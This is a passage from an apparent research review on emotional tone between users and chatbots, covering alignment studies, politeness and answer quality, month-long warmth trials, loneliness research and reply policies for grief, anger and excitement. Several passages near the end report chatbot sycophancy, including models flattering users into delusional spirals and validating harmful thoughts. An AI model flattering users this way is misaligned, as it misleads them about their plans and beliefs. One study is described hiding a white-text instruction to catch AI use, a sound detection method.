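where s is the standard deviation of the model's valence. If s is 0.4, the correlation is 0.29. If s is 0.1, it is only 0.07, although the user is exactly as responsive. The regression slope is 0.3 in both cases, so researchers should report it alongside the correlation.

A steady tone doesn't explain the result for the stories. The models' valence varied about as much as people's, with standard deviations of 0.397 and 0.403. Some of that variation came from differences between the four models, such as Claude's darker passages, but removing them would lower the models' standard deviation only to about 0.37. People's slope was also low, as well as their correlation. A steady tone may matter more with companions such as Replika, whose tone hardly changed in the tests with simulated users.

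### What people believe about their partner

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) found that people adapted their wording to computers more than to other people. In five experiments, participants took turns with a partner at naming pictures and finding the picture the partner had described. Participants believed that the partner was either a person or a computer, but a script supplied all the partner's responses. Participants tended to repeat the partner's words in both typing and speech.

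*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews this and later work on beliefs about a conversation partner. The typical task uses pictures with two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach". People reused their partner's word more often when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. In a 2006 experiment by Pearson and colleagues, they also reused the computer's word more often when a start-up screen presented the computer as basic rather than advanced, although the two systems behaved identically.

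People probably reuse a computer's words because they want it to understand them. Someone who doubts that it knows "coach" will say "bus" if the computer has already used that word. Branigan's group similarly argued in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (2010) that people align more with computers in order to communicate successfully. People also adapt more to children and non-native speakers than to adult native speakers, according to a 2021 study that Wu and Cai describe. They adapted more because the partner seemed limited, whether or not it was a machine.

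If so, the extra adaptation should disappear once people expect a machine to understand them. Newer results mostly fit this. Blevins found that ChatGPT's users adapted their function words about as much as people do with each other. Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, tested whether people copy a partner's habit of adding unnecessary words, such as "blue" in "the blue square" when the screen shows only one square. Across three experiments, participants copied a supposed computer about as much as a supposed person. In Li's 2025 experiment on speech, also in Wu and Cai's review, people imitated the same partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial.

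Jones and colleagues came close to testing the effect of belief in their picture game, where they did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. Only 12% of participants took GPT-5 for a person when it had its ordinary instructions, but 59% did when it was told to write short, humanlike descriptions. The overlap in wording did not reliably increase (p = .126) and stayed below the overlap between two people. This suggests that mistaking a model for a person isn't enough to produce human levels of adaptation. But the new instructions changed GPT-5's messages as well as people's beliefs, and the overlap depends on both partners. *Human Alignment*, which uses a game where two players try to agree on a word, does report that people's beliefs about their partner affect how they adapt.

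The old finding about computers probably doesn't carry over to emotional tone, because reusing "bus" may help a limited computer understand, but matching its cheerfulness won't. Voice research is somewhat closer to the question. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) describes experiments in which people shifted their pitch, loudness and speaking rate toward an artificial agent's. The size of the shift could depend on how polite and how human the agent seemed.

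### Obligation and sincerity

People match each other's tone partly out of good manners. Someone who answers a friend's good news flatly may hurt the friend's feelings. Most users presumably don't worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings, so they may not make the effort. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite research in which people became less polite during an interaction, and did so faster with AI than with other people. In another study they cite, people softened what they said to human partners but were more direct with AI. Politeness and tone matching are different, but feeling less obliged could reduce both.

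People still have some social responses to a machine. Castiello and colleagues gave a chatbot either the user's own personality or its opposite. Participants felt much more affiliation with the chatbot that resembled them, even though they knew it was an AI, according to *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, a research summary from Springer Nature Communities.

People may also give a chatbot's emotional wording little weight because they think nobody feels the emotion. They may then read "I'm so excited for you!" as a stock phrase. The evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment that Wu and Cai describe, readers were less ready to interpret an out-of-place remark as ironic when they thought an AI companion had made it. Irony requires intention, so readers seem to have assumed less intention behind the AI's words. They might similarly assume less feeling, but the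 experiment didn't test that.

Labelling a partner as human or AI can change how close people feel to it. In the two studies behind *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 492 people took part in a 15-minute exchange of increasingly personal questions, designed to bring strangers closer. In emotional exchanges, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the AI was labelled as human. This fits both explanations, because learning that a partner is an AI removes people's reason to be polite and makes them doubt its feelings. However, the studies measured closeness, and people who feel closer to a partner may not follow its tone more. In Hu's venting experiment, by contrast, the label made little difference to how much people's stress fell.

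### Closeness without following

Boyd and Markowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Psychology of Human Connection*, propose the machine-integrated relational adaptation model, in which people can grow close to a chatbot without any mutual adaptation. The model covers chatbots as companions and as tools that shape how people communicate with each other. Its central principles concern language mirroring, psychological closeness, trust, and whether AI replaces or improves people's other relationships.

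Mitiaeva and Xiao summarize the model as an account of what remains of communication accommodation theory when one partner can't adapt as a person would. A chatbot that mirrors the user's language gives the impression that each is responding to the other. The user then feels closer to the chatbot and trusts it more, even though there are no mental states behind its words. This can happen without any change in the user's own tone.

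People might also follow less because a chatbot that already mirrors and approves of them leaves them little approval to win. In accommodation theory, people converge partly to win approval. This explanation extends what Boyd and Markowitz propose. If it is right, people follow the chatbot weakly because it follows them strongly. They should then adapt more to a cooler chatbot, at least if they care what it seems to think of them.

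The personality experiment supports the link between resemblance and closeness, though copying a user's personality is different from following their mood from message to message. PsyPost's news report *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes findings that people tend to feel close to a chatbot when they feel it understands and validates them. But mirroring may not be enough to give them that feeling. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) warns that users may not notice a chatbot's hidden adaptation, or may not see it as part of a coherent personality, so adapting more could make the chatbot feel less personal.

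### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish most of these explanations by varying the partner's label, tone and role separately. They could show people the same replies under a "human" or an "AI" label. They could keep the model's tone steady, or vary it at random regardless of what the user writes. They could also let either the user or the model set the task. The table shows how each change should affect how closely people follow the partner's tone.

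| Explanation | "Human" label instead of "AI" | Random variation instead of a steady tone | Model sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow every partner weakly | No change | Still weak | No change |
| People keep to their own plan | No change | Still weak | Closer |
| The user's role requires no following | No change | Still weak | Closer |
| The model's tone hardly varies | No change | Higher correlation, same slope | No change |
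| People feel no obligation to a machine | Closer | Still weak | No change |
| People discount unfelt emotion | Closer | Still weak | No change |
| The model already mirrors the user | No change | Higher correlation and steeper slope | No change |

A "still weak" correlation can be slightly higher than before, because more variation in the model's tone raises the correlation whenever people follow that tone at all. The last explanation predicts a steeper slope only if the model mirrored the user before the change, so the comparison for that explanation should start with a mirroring model rather than a steady one.

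The explanations based on plans and roles make the same predictions in the table. To separate them, researchers could ask some people to write down a plan for the story before they start, without changing who sets the task. If the plan explanation is right, these people should follow the model's tone less than others in the same role.

To separate obligation from sincerity, a study has to label the writer and the reader separately, because a partner both writes messages and reads the answers. Researchers could tell one group of participants that a person wrote the messages in advance but will never see their answers, and a second group that an AI writes the messages but a person reads the answers. If people follow a tone out of consideration for the reader, the second group should follow it more closely. If they follow only emotions they believe someone felt, the first group should follow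 it more closely.

The voice study *Top-down effect of apparent humanness on vocal alignment* distinguished the effect of a machine-like voice from the effect of believing that the speaker is a machine. Participants heard either natural or synthetic voices, and the researchers separately varied whether a label and picture presented the speaker as a human or a device. The same design would work for emotional tone in text.

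Such an experiment would need more people than the story studies had. The human label might raise the average correlation for people following the model from 0.09 to 0.23, the average for models following people in Fundal and Bizzoni's stories. About 125 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that change, if the correlations varied as much between stories as they did there. An effect half that size would need about 500 in each group.

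## What does emotional tone change beyond the tone of the conversation?

Tone can matter even if users hardly match the chatbot's. An angry user may get a better or worse answer than a polite one, and may still be irritable when writing to a colleague afterwards. A warm chatbot may affect how people feel after weeks of use, even if their messages never sound like its replies.

### Do polite users get better answers?

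*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o did slightly better when the user was rude. Dobariya and Kumar wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, and GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions out of 50.

Larger tests don't show that rudeness improves answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that very rude prompts usually did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, except in a few humanities tasks such as philosophy and professional law, and the effects shrank when the researchers pooled all subjects.

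Scores also vary when the tone stays the same. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 88.63% when the user flattered it and 88.47% when the user was very polite. Its scores in the ten very polite runs ranged from 87.72% to 89.82%.

An older test of GPT-4 used eight levels of politeness. According to *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the lowest score (73.86%) and the highest (79.09%) came from neighbouring levels, the third and fourth rudest. Scores for the rudest and politest prompts differed by less than a percentage point. If politeness mattered much, the scores should have risen or fallen more steadily.

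However, multiple-choice questions leave little room for tone to make a difference. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had 200 American supervisors ask GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a company whose new toy had led to health complaints. The supervisors then asked for two revisions in a randomly assigned tone. Some praised GPT-4o and told it to feel proud, some blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, some were angry, and the rest stayed neutral. Four raters judged how much the statement improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially).

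| Tone of the requests | Rated improvement | p value compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 | .007 |
| Anger | 3.53 | .036 |
| Blame | 3.32 | .257 |
| Neutral | 2.84 | – |

Praise and anger both led to better results than a neutral tone, so kindness can't be the whole explanation. The length of the request didn't explain the difference. Perhaps an emotional request suggests that the user wants a bigger change. Someone who writes "This is a disgrace, fix it" is asking for more than someone who writes "Please revise this".

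The result for anger is less certain than its p value suggests, because the comparisons with neutral seem to treat each person's two revisions as independent, giving 268 ratings from about 131 people. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the t statistic would fall from 3.28 to about 2.7 for praise and from 2.72 to about 2.2 for anger. The threshold for significance is about 2.6, so only the result for praise would remain significant.

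The raters did not know the participants' assigned tones, but Bernays and colleagues also had them check whether participants had expressed the right emotion, which is hard to do without reading the messages and working out the assignment. They also excluded 64 of the 200 participants for not asking for a public statement of about 400 words. Losing about a third of the sample after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than tone.

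In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o for advice on an ethical dilemma. A company could warn its customers and risk collapse and the loss of 200 jobs, or stay silent and endanger the public. GPT-4o itself then scored how much weight each answer gave to the public's interests and to the company's. The overall differences between tones were marginal (p = .053 for the public's interests and .056 for the company's), and Bernays and colleagues describe them differently in each part of the paper.

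| Part of the paper | Anger | Blame | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Less weight on the company | More weight on the public | – |
| Results | Less weight on the public | Less weight on the company | No difference |
| Discussion | Less weight on the company | – | More weight on ethical principles |

Only the results section gives numbers, and one of them is impossible as described. After blame, the scores for the company's interests averaged 1.08, with a standard deviation of 0.99. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation for that average can be at most about 0.57, so some scores must have been below 1. We can't tell from these results whether an angry user gets different ethical advice. The evidence from personal conflicts is better. Li and colleagues found that models withheld more of their criticism when told that the user was upset.

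### Do people carry their tone over to others?

After the two tasks, the supervisors answered an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten an important testing step before a product release. They had to write the reply without AI. To detect AI use, the researchers hid white text in the task with an instruction to use the word "oblivious". Only someone who pasted the task into a chatbot was likely to follow it. They excluded 19 replies that contained the word.

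Two raters scored the remaining 151 replies from 1 to 5. Supervisors who had blamed GPT-4o wrote more negatively to Jamie than those who had praised it.

| Rating of the email | After blame | After praise |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

Bernays and colleagues do not show that people who blamed the chatbot or people who praised it differed from the neutral group, so blame may have made people harsher, or praise may have made them kinder. The researchers also report no difference for people who had been angry at GPT-4o, which would be surprising if hostility in general carried over.

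Blame may have had a more specific effect. These supervisors had practised telling someone to be ashamed of poor work, and then heard from an employee who had done poor work. They could easily have reused the same phrases, or assumed that the researchers wanted them to continue that way. They also wrote the email within minutes of the other tasks, so the experiment can't show whether people who insult chatbots every day become ruder to their colleagues.

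The researchers assigned the users' emotions, so whatever carried over came from what the users had been writing, not from the chatbot's tone. We still don't know whether a chatbot's tone affects how its users treat other people.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 that differed in manner. They asked participants to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Other long studies of chatbots usually compare people who use them more with people who use them less, which provides little evidence about the effects of tone.

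The researchers made the versions by steering, the method the Anthropic researchers used on Claude's emotion concepts. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", meaning that the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
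|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 points |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A warmer manner made people slightly happier in the moment and more attached to the chatbot, but did not improve their emotional health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the study's four weeks was probably tiny.

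The warmer versions' advantage in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The benefit to mood fell by 0.12 points per session with the warmer versions and by 0.04 with the colder ones. If both estimates are right, the difference in mood would shrink from about 3.3 points to 1.8 over the 20 sessions. But only the decline with the warmer versions was statistically significant, and that doesn't prove that the two rates of decline differ.

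People became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version and liked the most extreme one less. The researchers estimate that the median chatbot released in 2025 was a little over halfway between their neutral and moderate versions in warmth.

These results concern a chatbot's usual manner, not how closely it mirrors its user's tone. The warmer versions also claimed to have experiences of their own, so they differed in more than emotional tone. No long experiment described here varied mirroring while keeping the chatbot's average warmth the same.

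### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial that also varied the chatbot's manner. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

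*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first analysis, reporting that users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent with ChatGPT. But the revised version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues), reports no significant effect of the assigned mode or topic on any of the four outcomes.

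The revised conclusion is easier to believe because adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose an engaging voice leads cheerful people to talk for an hour a day, while only lonely people type for that long. Comparing people who use ChatGPT for an hour a day would then make the voice seem to reduce loneliness, even though it had changed nobody's mood. The trial could still have missed small effects. With about 327 people per mode, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, before any gain in precision from adjusting for starting levels.

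The trial also hints at who follows whom. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as affection, in the conversations. The engaging voice produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, but its users' messages did not show the same increase. This resembles the result from the stories, though the classifiers count types of behavior and don't track how tone changes from one message to the next.

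### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

By the end of the trial, participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less. Everyone had used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the same changes would have happened without it.

The clearer pattern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study and had less contact with others. The heaviest users, the top tenth, also became more emotionally dependent on it. But people chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone who has just lost a friend may talk to ChatGPT more because they are lonely, and might have become lonelier even without it.

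Heavy emotional use is also rare, so an average over all users can hide it. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a given emotional cue in almost none of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half.

Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. In total, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26–30% had recently used a chatbot socially, for example for company or advice on life decisions.

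Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

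In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to people's general sense of connection being stable and hard to shift. Measurement error could also produce it. Suppose chatbots don't affect loneliness, but lonelier people use them more. True loneliness has a correlation of 0.8 from one survey to the next and 0.3 with chatbot use. If half the variance in the loneliness scores is random error, a regression that controls for the earlier score will still give chatbot use a standardised coefficient of about 0.09 for later loneliness, because use reflects some of the loneliness that the earlier score missed. If only a tenth of the variance is error, the coefficient falls to about 0.02.

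A single question usually has more measurement error than a longer questionnaire, so the two results are what we would expect if chatbots had no effect, but they also fit a small harmful effect on short-term feelings. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Other observational studies raise similar concerns about companion chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Reddit users who took up AI companions wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than similar users who did not. The companion users also expressed more emotion and grief, perhaps partly because they had become more open. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions, though they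 may have sought support because they already felt worse.

Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot have found less. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which talking to a randomly chosen student reduced students' loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot, which did no better than keeping a journal.

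Short daily chats therefore seem neither to cure loneliness nor to cause much of it. This doesn't show that heavy use is harmless, because ten minutes a day is very different from several hours, and researchers could hardly assign vulnerable people to that much use.

### Whom people turn to next time

Talking to a chatbot about feelings may change whom people choose to confide in, even if it doesn't change their mood. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another, and both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive.

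People rated the AI's empathy above a human listener's only if they had chosen the AI. But a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had wanted an AI. Replies that seem equally warm can therefore affect people differently, depending on what the users wanted.

People who had talked to the AI were also more likely to choose an AI for their next emotional experience (70.1%, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person). This held whichever partner they had originally preferred. But the human option was always a stranger, so people who chose the AI might still have preferred a friend.

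Shi, Fang and colleagues studied the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial to see whether such a shift lasts. They could choose an AI, a person or both for discussing personal issues, and "person" could include people the participants knew. The table shows the share who chose each option at the start and after 28 days.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a person, start | Chose a person, end |
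|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Practical | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The topics people discussed with ChatGPT seem to have affected their preferences more than daily use did. Daily use alone was not enough, since the preferences of people who discussed practical topics every day hardly changed.

The result is less certain because the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the practical group chose AI. With about 327 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (z = 3.4). More than half of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, and those who disliked confiding in a machine may have dropped out of the personal group more often. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, but the people who stayed in each group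 may have differed in other ways.

ChatGPT's validation of users' feelings may have contributed to the shift. Each standard-deviation increase in how often it validated a user's feelings was associated with 1.98 times the odds of that user choosing AI at the end. But the same increase in how often users shared their problems was associated with 1.91 times the odds. Neither behavior was experimentally assigned, and people who tell ChatGPT more about their problems also give it more feelings to validate.

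## How should a chatbot respond to a user's mood, and how can that be tested?

A chatbot can match a user's mood, keep the same tone whatever the user feels, or acknowledge the feeling and then continue at a different emotional level. Developers favour one of these policies whenever they choose rewards for post-training or write a system prompt, even if they never discuss tone.

A single valence score per reply can fail to detect the third policy. Suppose a message scores −0.8, and the reply opens with a sympathetic sentence at −0.6 followed by two practical ones at 0.2. The reply averages −0.07, the same as three vague sentences at −0.07 that offer neither sympathy nor help. Researchers therefore need to score the opening of a reply separately from the rest.

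### Grief, anger and excitement

The invented replies below show each policy in three situations.

| Situation | Match the tone | Hold a steady tone | Acknowledge, then shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's mother died on Tuesday | "This is heartbreaking. Nothing feels right after a loss like that." | "I'm sorry for your loss. I can help with the funeral or the paperwork." | "I'm so sorry. Would you like to tell me about her, or is there something you have to get done today?" |
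| A script has deleted the user's settings twice | "That's infuriating. Whoever wrote this should be ashamed." | "This version makes a copy of the settings first." | "Losing them twice is maddening. This version makes a copy first." |
| The user will quit a job on Monday to sell an untested app | "Amazing! Monday is the start of something huge!" | "How many people have paid for the app?" | "It's exciting to have built something of your own. Before you quit, has anyone paid for it?" |

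Someone whose mother has just died may feel less alone if the reply is as sad as their message. But if every later reply is equally sad, the chatbot only adds more sadness. A steady reply is useful to someone who has to arrange a funeral by Friday, but it can seem heartless to someone who wants to talk about their mother. The third policy can help both people, but if the shift comes too early, it sounds like the chatbot is trying to hurry the person along.

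People seem to want some emotion in such replies. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?* (Huang, Xu and Hong, 2026), 51 people chose among three prewritten replies to each of 12 situations. They later gave the moderately emotional replies an average satisfaction rating of 7.98, the deeply emotional ones 7.96 and the unemotional ones 4.96. Opinions of the deeply emotional replies varied much more, and nine people who had initially preferred deep emotion switched to moderate, often because the deep replies seemed exaggerated or artificial. People mostly chose deep or moderate emotion for a loved one's death and more often chose moderate for regret over past mistakes, though no two situations differed by a statistically significant amount.

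A chatbot can try to shift a user's mood by helping them reinterpret what happened. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people's negative emotions fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale after an AI offered new interpretations of their situation. Their positive emotions hardly changed (+0.05), so the interpretations may have brought relief without making people more cheerful. Some participants in high distress wanted more direct comfort.

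*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) argues that an empathic tone is not enough, because people also need to revise the beliefs that keep their distress going. Its title reports a sustained reduction in distress after one session with a chatbot designed to help them do this. But the comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so the trial can't show whether the reduction came from revising beliefs or from talking to any chatbot. Unlike many people going through a breakup, a mourner may also have no mistaken belief to revise. A first reply to grief should probably acknowledge the loss and let the user decide when to move on.

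When a user is angry about a bug, the chatbot should usually turn to the fix sooner, because a fix will help more than sympathy. A matching reply can also endorse the user's explanation along with the feeling. If the user's own computer deleted the settings, the reply in the table insults a programmer who wasn't at fault. A steady reply avoids this and saves time, but an apology or a brief acknowledgement adds only a little length.

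Acknowledging a user's mood in every message may be worse than never acknowledging it. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found an exercise-coaching chatbot less enjoyable and less satisfying when it expressed empathy in every message than when it expressed none. The empathetic version also wrote longer replies, which may be the actual reason participants liked it less.

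Excitement about a dubious plan is the hardest case, because an enthusiastic reply also sounds like a favourable opinion of the plan. Suppose a user gives the plan a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The user assumes that the chatbot responds enthusiastically to 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, so each enthusiastic reply should double the odds. After three such replies, the odds are 12 to 1, and the user is 92% confident. But if the chatbot matches the user's excitement whatever the plan, its enthusiasm carries no information, and the user should still be at 60%. The user reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot.

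*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a fuller version of this process, with perfectly rational users who don't know that the chatbot tends to agree with them. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more simulated users became confident of something false, which very rarely happened with an impartial chatbot. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it affects real people.

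In the real conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One compared a user's idea to the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". These logs document delusional spirals, so the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

A steady reply about paying customers avoids false encouragement, but an excited user may take it as disapproval and stop asking. Under the third policy, the chatbot can echo the user's pleasure in what they have built without endorsing the plan. CompanionBench, the test of companion chatbots described earlier, gives its lowest mark to replies that dampen a happy user's mood. That makes sense when the user shares good news and has nothing left to decide, but it is a bad rule when the user has a plan they can still change.

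### What happens when researchers vary how a machine adapts?

Few experiments vary emotional adaptation directly. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed 42 university students about studying, sleep and caffeine. For one group, the robot adapted its next line to the emotion that software had detected in the student's last answer, and changed its eye colour to match. For the other, it used neutral lines and kept its eye lights off.

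The students rated the adaptive robot as more emotionally responsive, at 29.1 on average against 22.3. They did not become more emotional or disclose more about themselves overall, nor did the robot persuade them more. This resembles the story experiments, in which people followed the models only weakly if at all. But the analysis included only 34 students, so a difference had to be very large, about one standard deviation, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

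Some of the robot study's numbers are also wrong. The paper gives p = .001 for a t statistic of 2.12, but the correct value is about .04. On two questions, students with the adaptive robot reportedly gave more emotional answers, but the other group's averages (0.5 and 0.8) are below the lowest possible rating of 1. The difference in perceived responsiveness remains after recalculation. Matching may not be the cause, though, since a robot that expressed emotions at random might also have seemed more responsive than one that expressed none.

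Buracchio and colleagues excluded three conversations in which the robot matched students' emotions poorly, but ordinary users would encounter such failures. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), 16 people used a therapy system whose avatars mirrored their emotions. Accurate mirroring made the conversation more engaging, but the avatars sometimes reacted when the user had expressed no emotion, and such errors could spoil the effect.

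The best-known figure on people's preference for being mirrored comes from Oxford-led experiments by Castiello and colleagues. The third experiment compared a chatbot that had the user's own personality with one that had the opposite personality, and 64% of the 100 participants felt more affiliation with the one that resembled them. The measure of affiliation included ratings of how similar, close and understood they felt.

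A UX Magazine article about the same experiments concludes that about a third of people connected more with their opposite. But the other 36% may include people who rated both chatbots equally. Some people may also have rated the opposite chatbot higher by chance. The average preference for the similar chatbot was only 0.57 standard deviations, so if everyone had exactly this preference and all other variation was noise, about 28% would still have rated the opposite chatbot higher. No personality trait predicted a preference for the opposite, as we would expect if much of the 36% were noise. The study did not measure how many people disliked being mirrored.

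The 64% may not show a preference for mirroring either. The chatbot with the user's own personality also sounded much more positive than the opposite one (d = 1.0). Most people probably describe themselves as fairly agreeable and calm, so their opposite would be disagreeable and anxious. Participants may have preferred the nicer chatbot, not the more similar one. As this explanation predicts, more agreeable people showed a stronger preference for the chatbot that resembled them.

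The first experiment helps to separate the two explanations. People with more anxiety tended to feel closer to an anxious chatbot (a correlation of 0.30), so resemblance seems to matter. But on average, participants felt closer to the relaxed chatbot, so a developer who wants users to feel close to a chatbot has little reason to make it sound anxious with everyone. The experiment also doesn't show that an anxious tone helps anxious people.

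None of the three experiments tested a chatbot that became sadder or happier as the user did.

### Should users choose the tone?

UX Magazine argues that designers should let users set a chatbot's tone instead of guessing it from their messages. A user could then ask for sympathy one day and plain facts the next. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

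Users disagree about what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behavior, for example because it had supported someone through a hard time, and 9.5% raised serious concerns, such as that it validated harmful thoughts. A rule against all validation would take away something the first group values.

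Letting users choose a chatbot's reply style may not help them cope better, however. *Moodie* (2026) gave people with a fear of missing out a chatbot with two reply styles, emotional support and practical suggestions, and compared it with ordinary GPT-4o. After a week, people blamed themselves less and ruminated less with either chatbot, with no reliable difference between the two. The study was small, and users may value control even when it doesn't improve their mood.

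Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, raise a deeper problem with relying on choice. A relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants, so later approval may partly be a product of the relationship. They propose judging such relationships by whether they support the person's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). Suppose a man going through a divorce picks a chatbot that always shares his sadness. Six months later he still prefers it, but he has stopped calling his brother. His preference is sincere, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has been good for him.

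Talking to a chatbot may change whom people prefer to confide in. In the month-long trial that Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed, people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT became more likely to choose an AI as a confidant. But this change isn't always harmful. Someone with no one else to confide in may be better off with a chatbot, and a company that overrides users' choices for their own good can misjudge what is good for them. One compromise is to let users choose the chatbot's tone, then ask them some weeks later whether they are happy with how using it has affected the rest of their lives.

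A third position is that matching can make distress worse. UX Magazine describes a possible loop in which a system that developers train for rapport learns to sound anxious with anxious users, who then write more anxiously, which the system matches again. Whether such a loop grows depends on three numbers. Suppose that after an unusually dark message, a share p of the user's gloom persists by itself, the chatbot follows the user with slope a, and the user follows the chatbot with slope b. The gloom in the user's next message is then

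(p + ab) × the gloom in the last one

The gloom fades if p + ab is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Heffner and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, p was 0.21, a was about 0.59 and b was 0.35, so p + ab was about 0.42. If a user wrote a message 4 points darker than usual, the next would be 1.7 points darker and the one after that 0.7. With a steady chatbot, the next message would be only 0.8 points darker. In this example, matching slows the recovery but doesn't make the gloom grow. The real effect of matching may be smaller, since b may partly reflect moods that the scoring missed.

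But averages can hide people at greater risk. If someone ruminates so much that p is 0.8, the same a and b give 1.01, and their gloom wouldn't fade. The formula also covers only tone, so it doesn't account for harmful advice given gently, such as Replika's.

People can also become dependent on a chatbot without a spiral. In the month-long British trial described earlier, warmer chatbots made people more attached without improving their emotional health. A chatbot that keeps a steady tone can still have this effect if the tone is warm.

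### OpenAI's rules and the 2025 rollback

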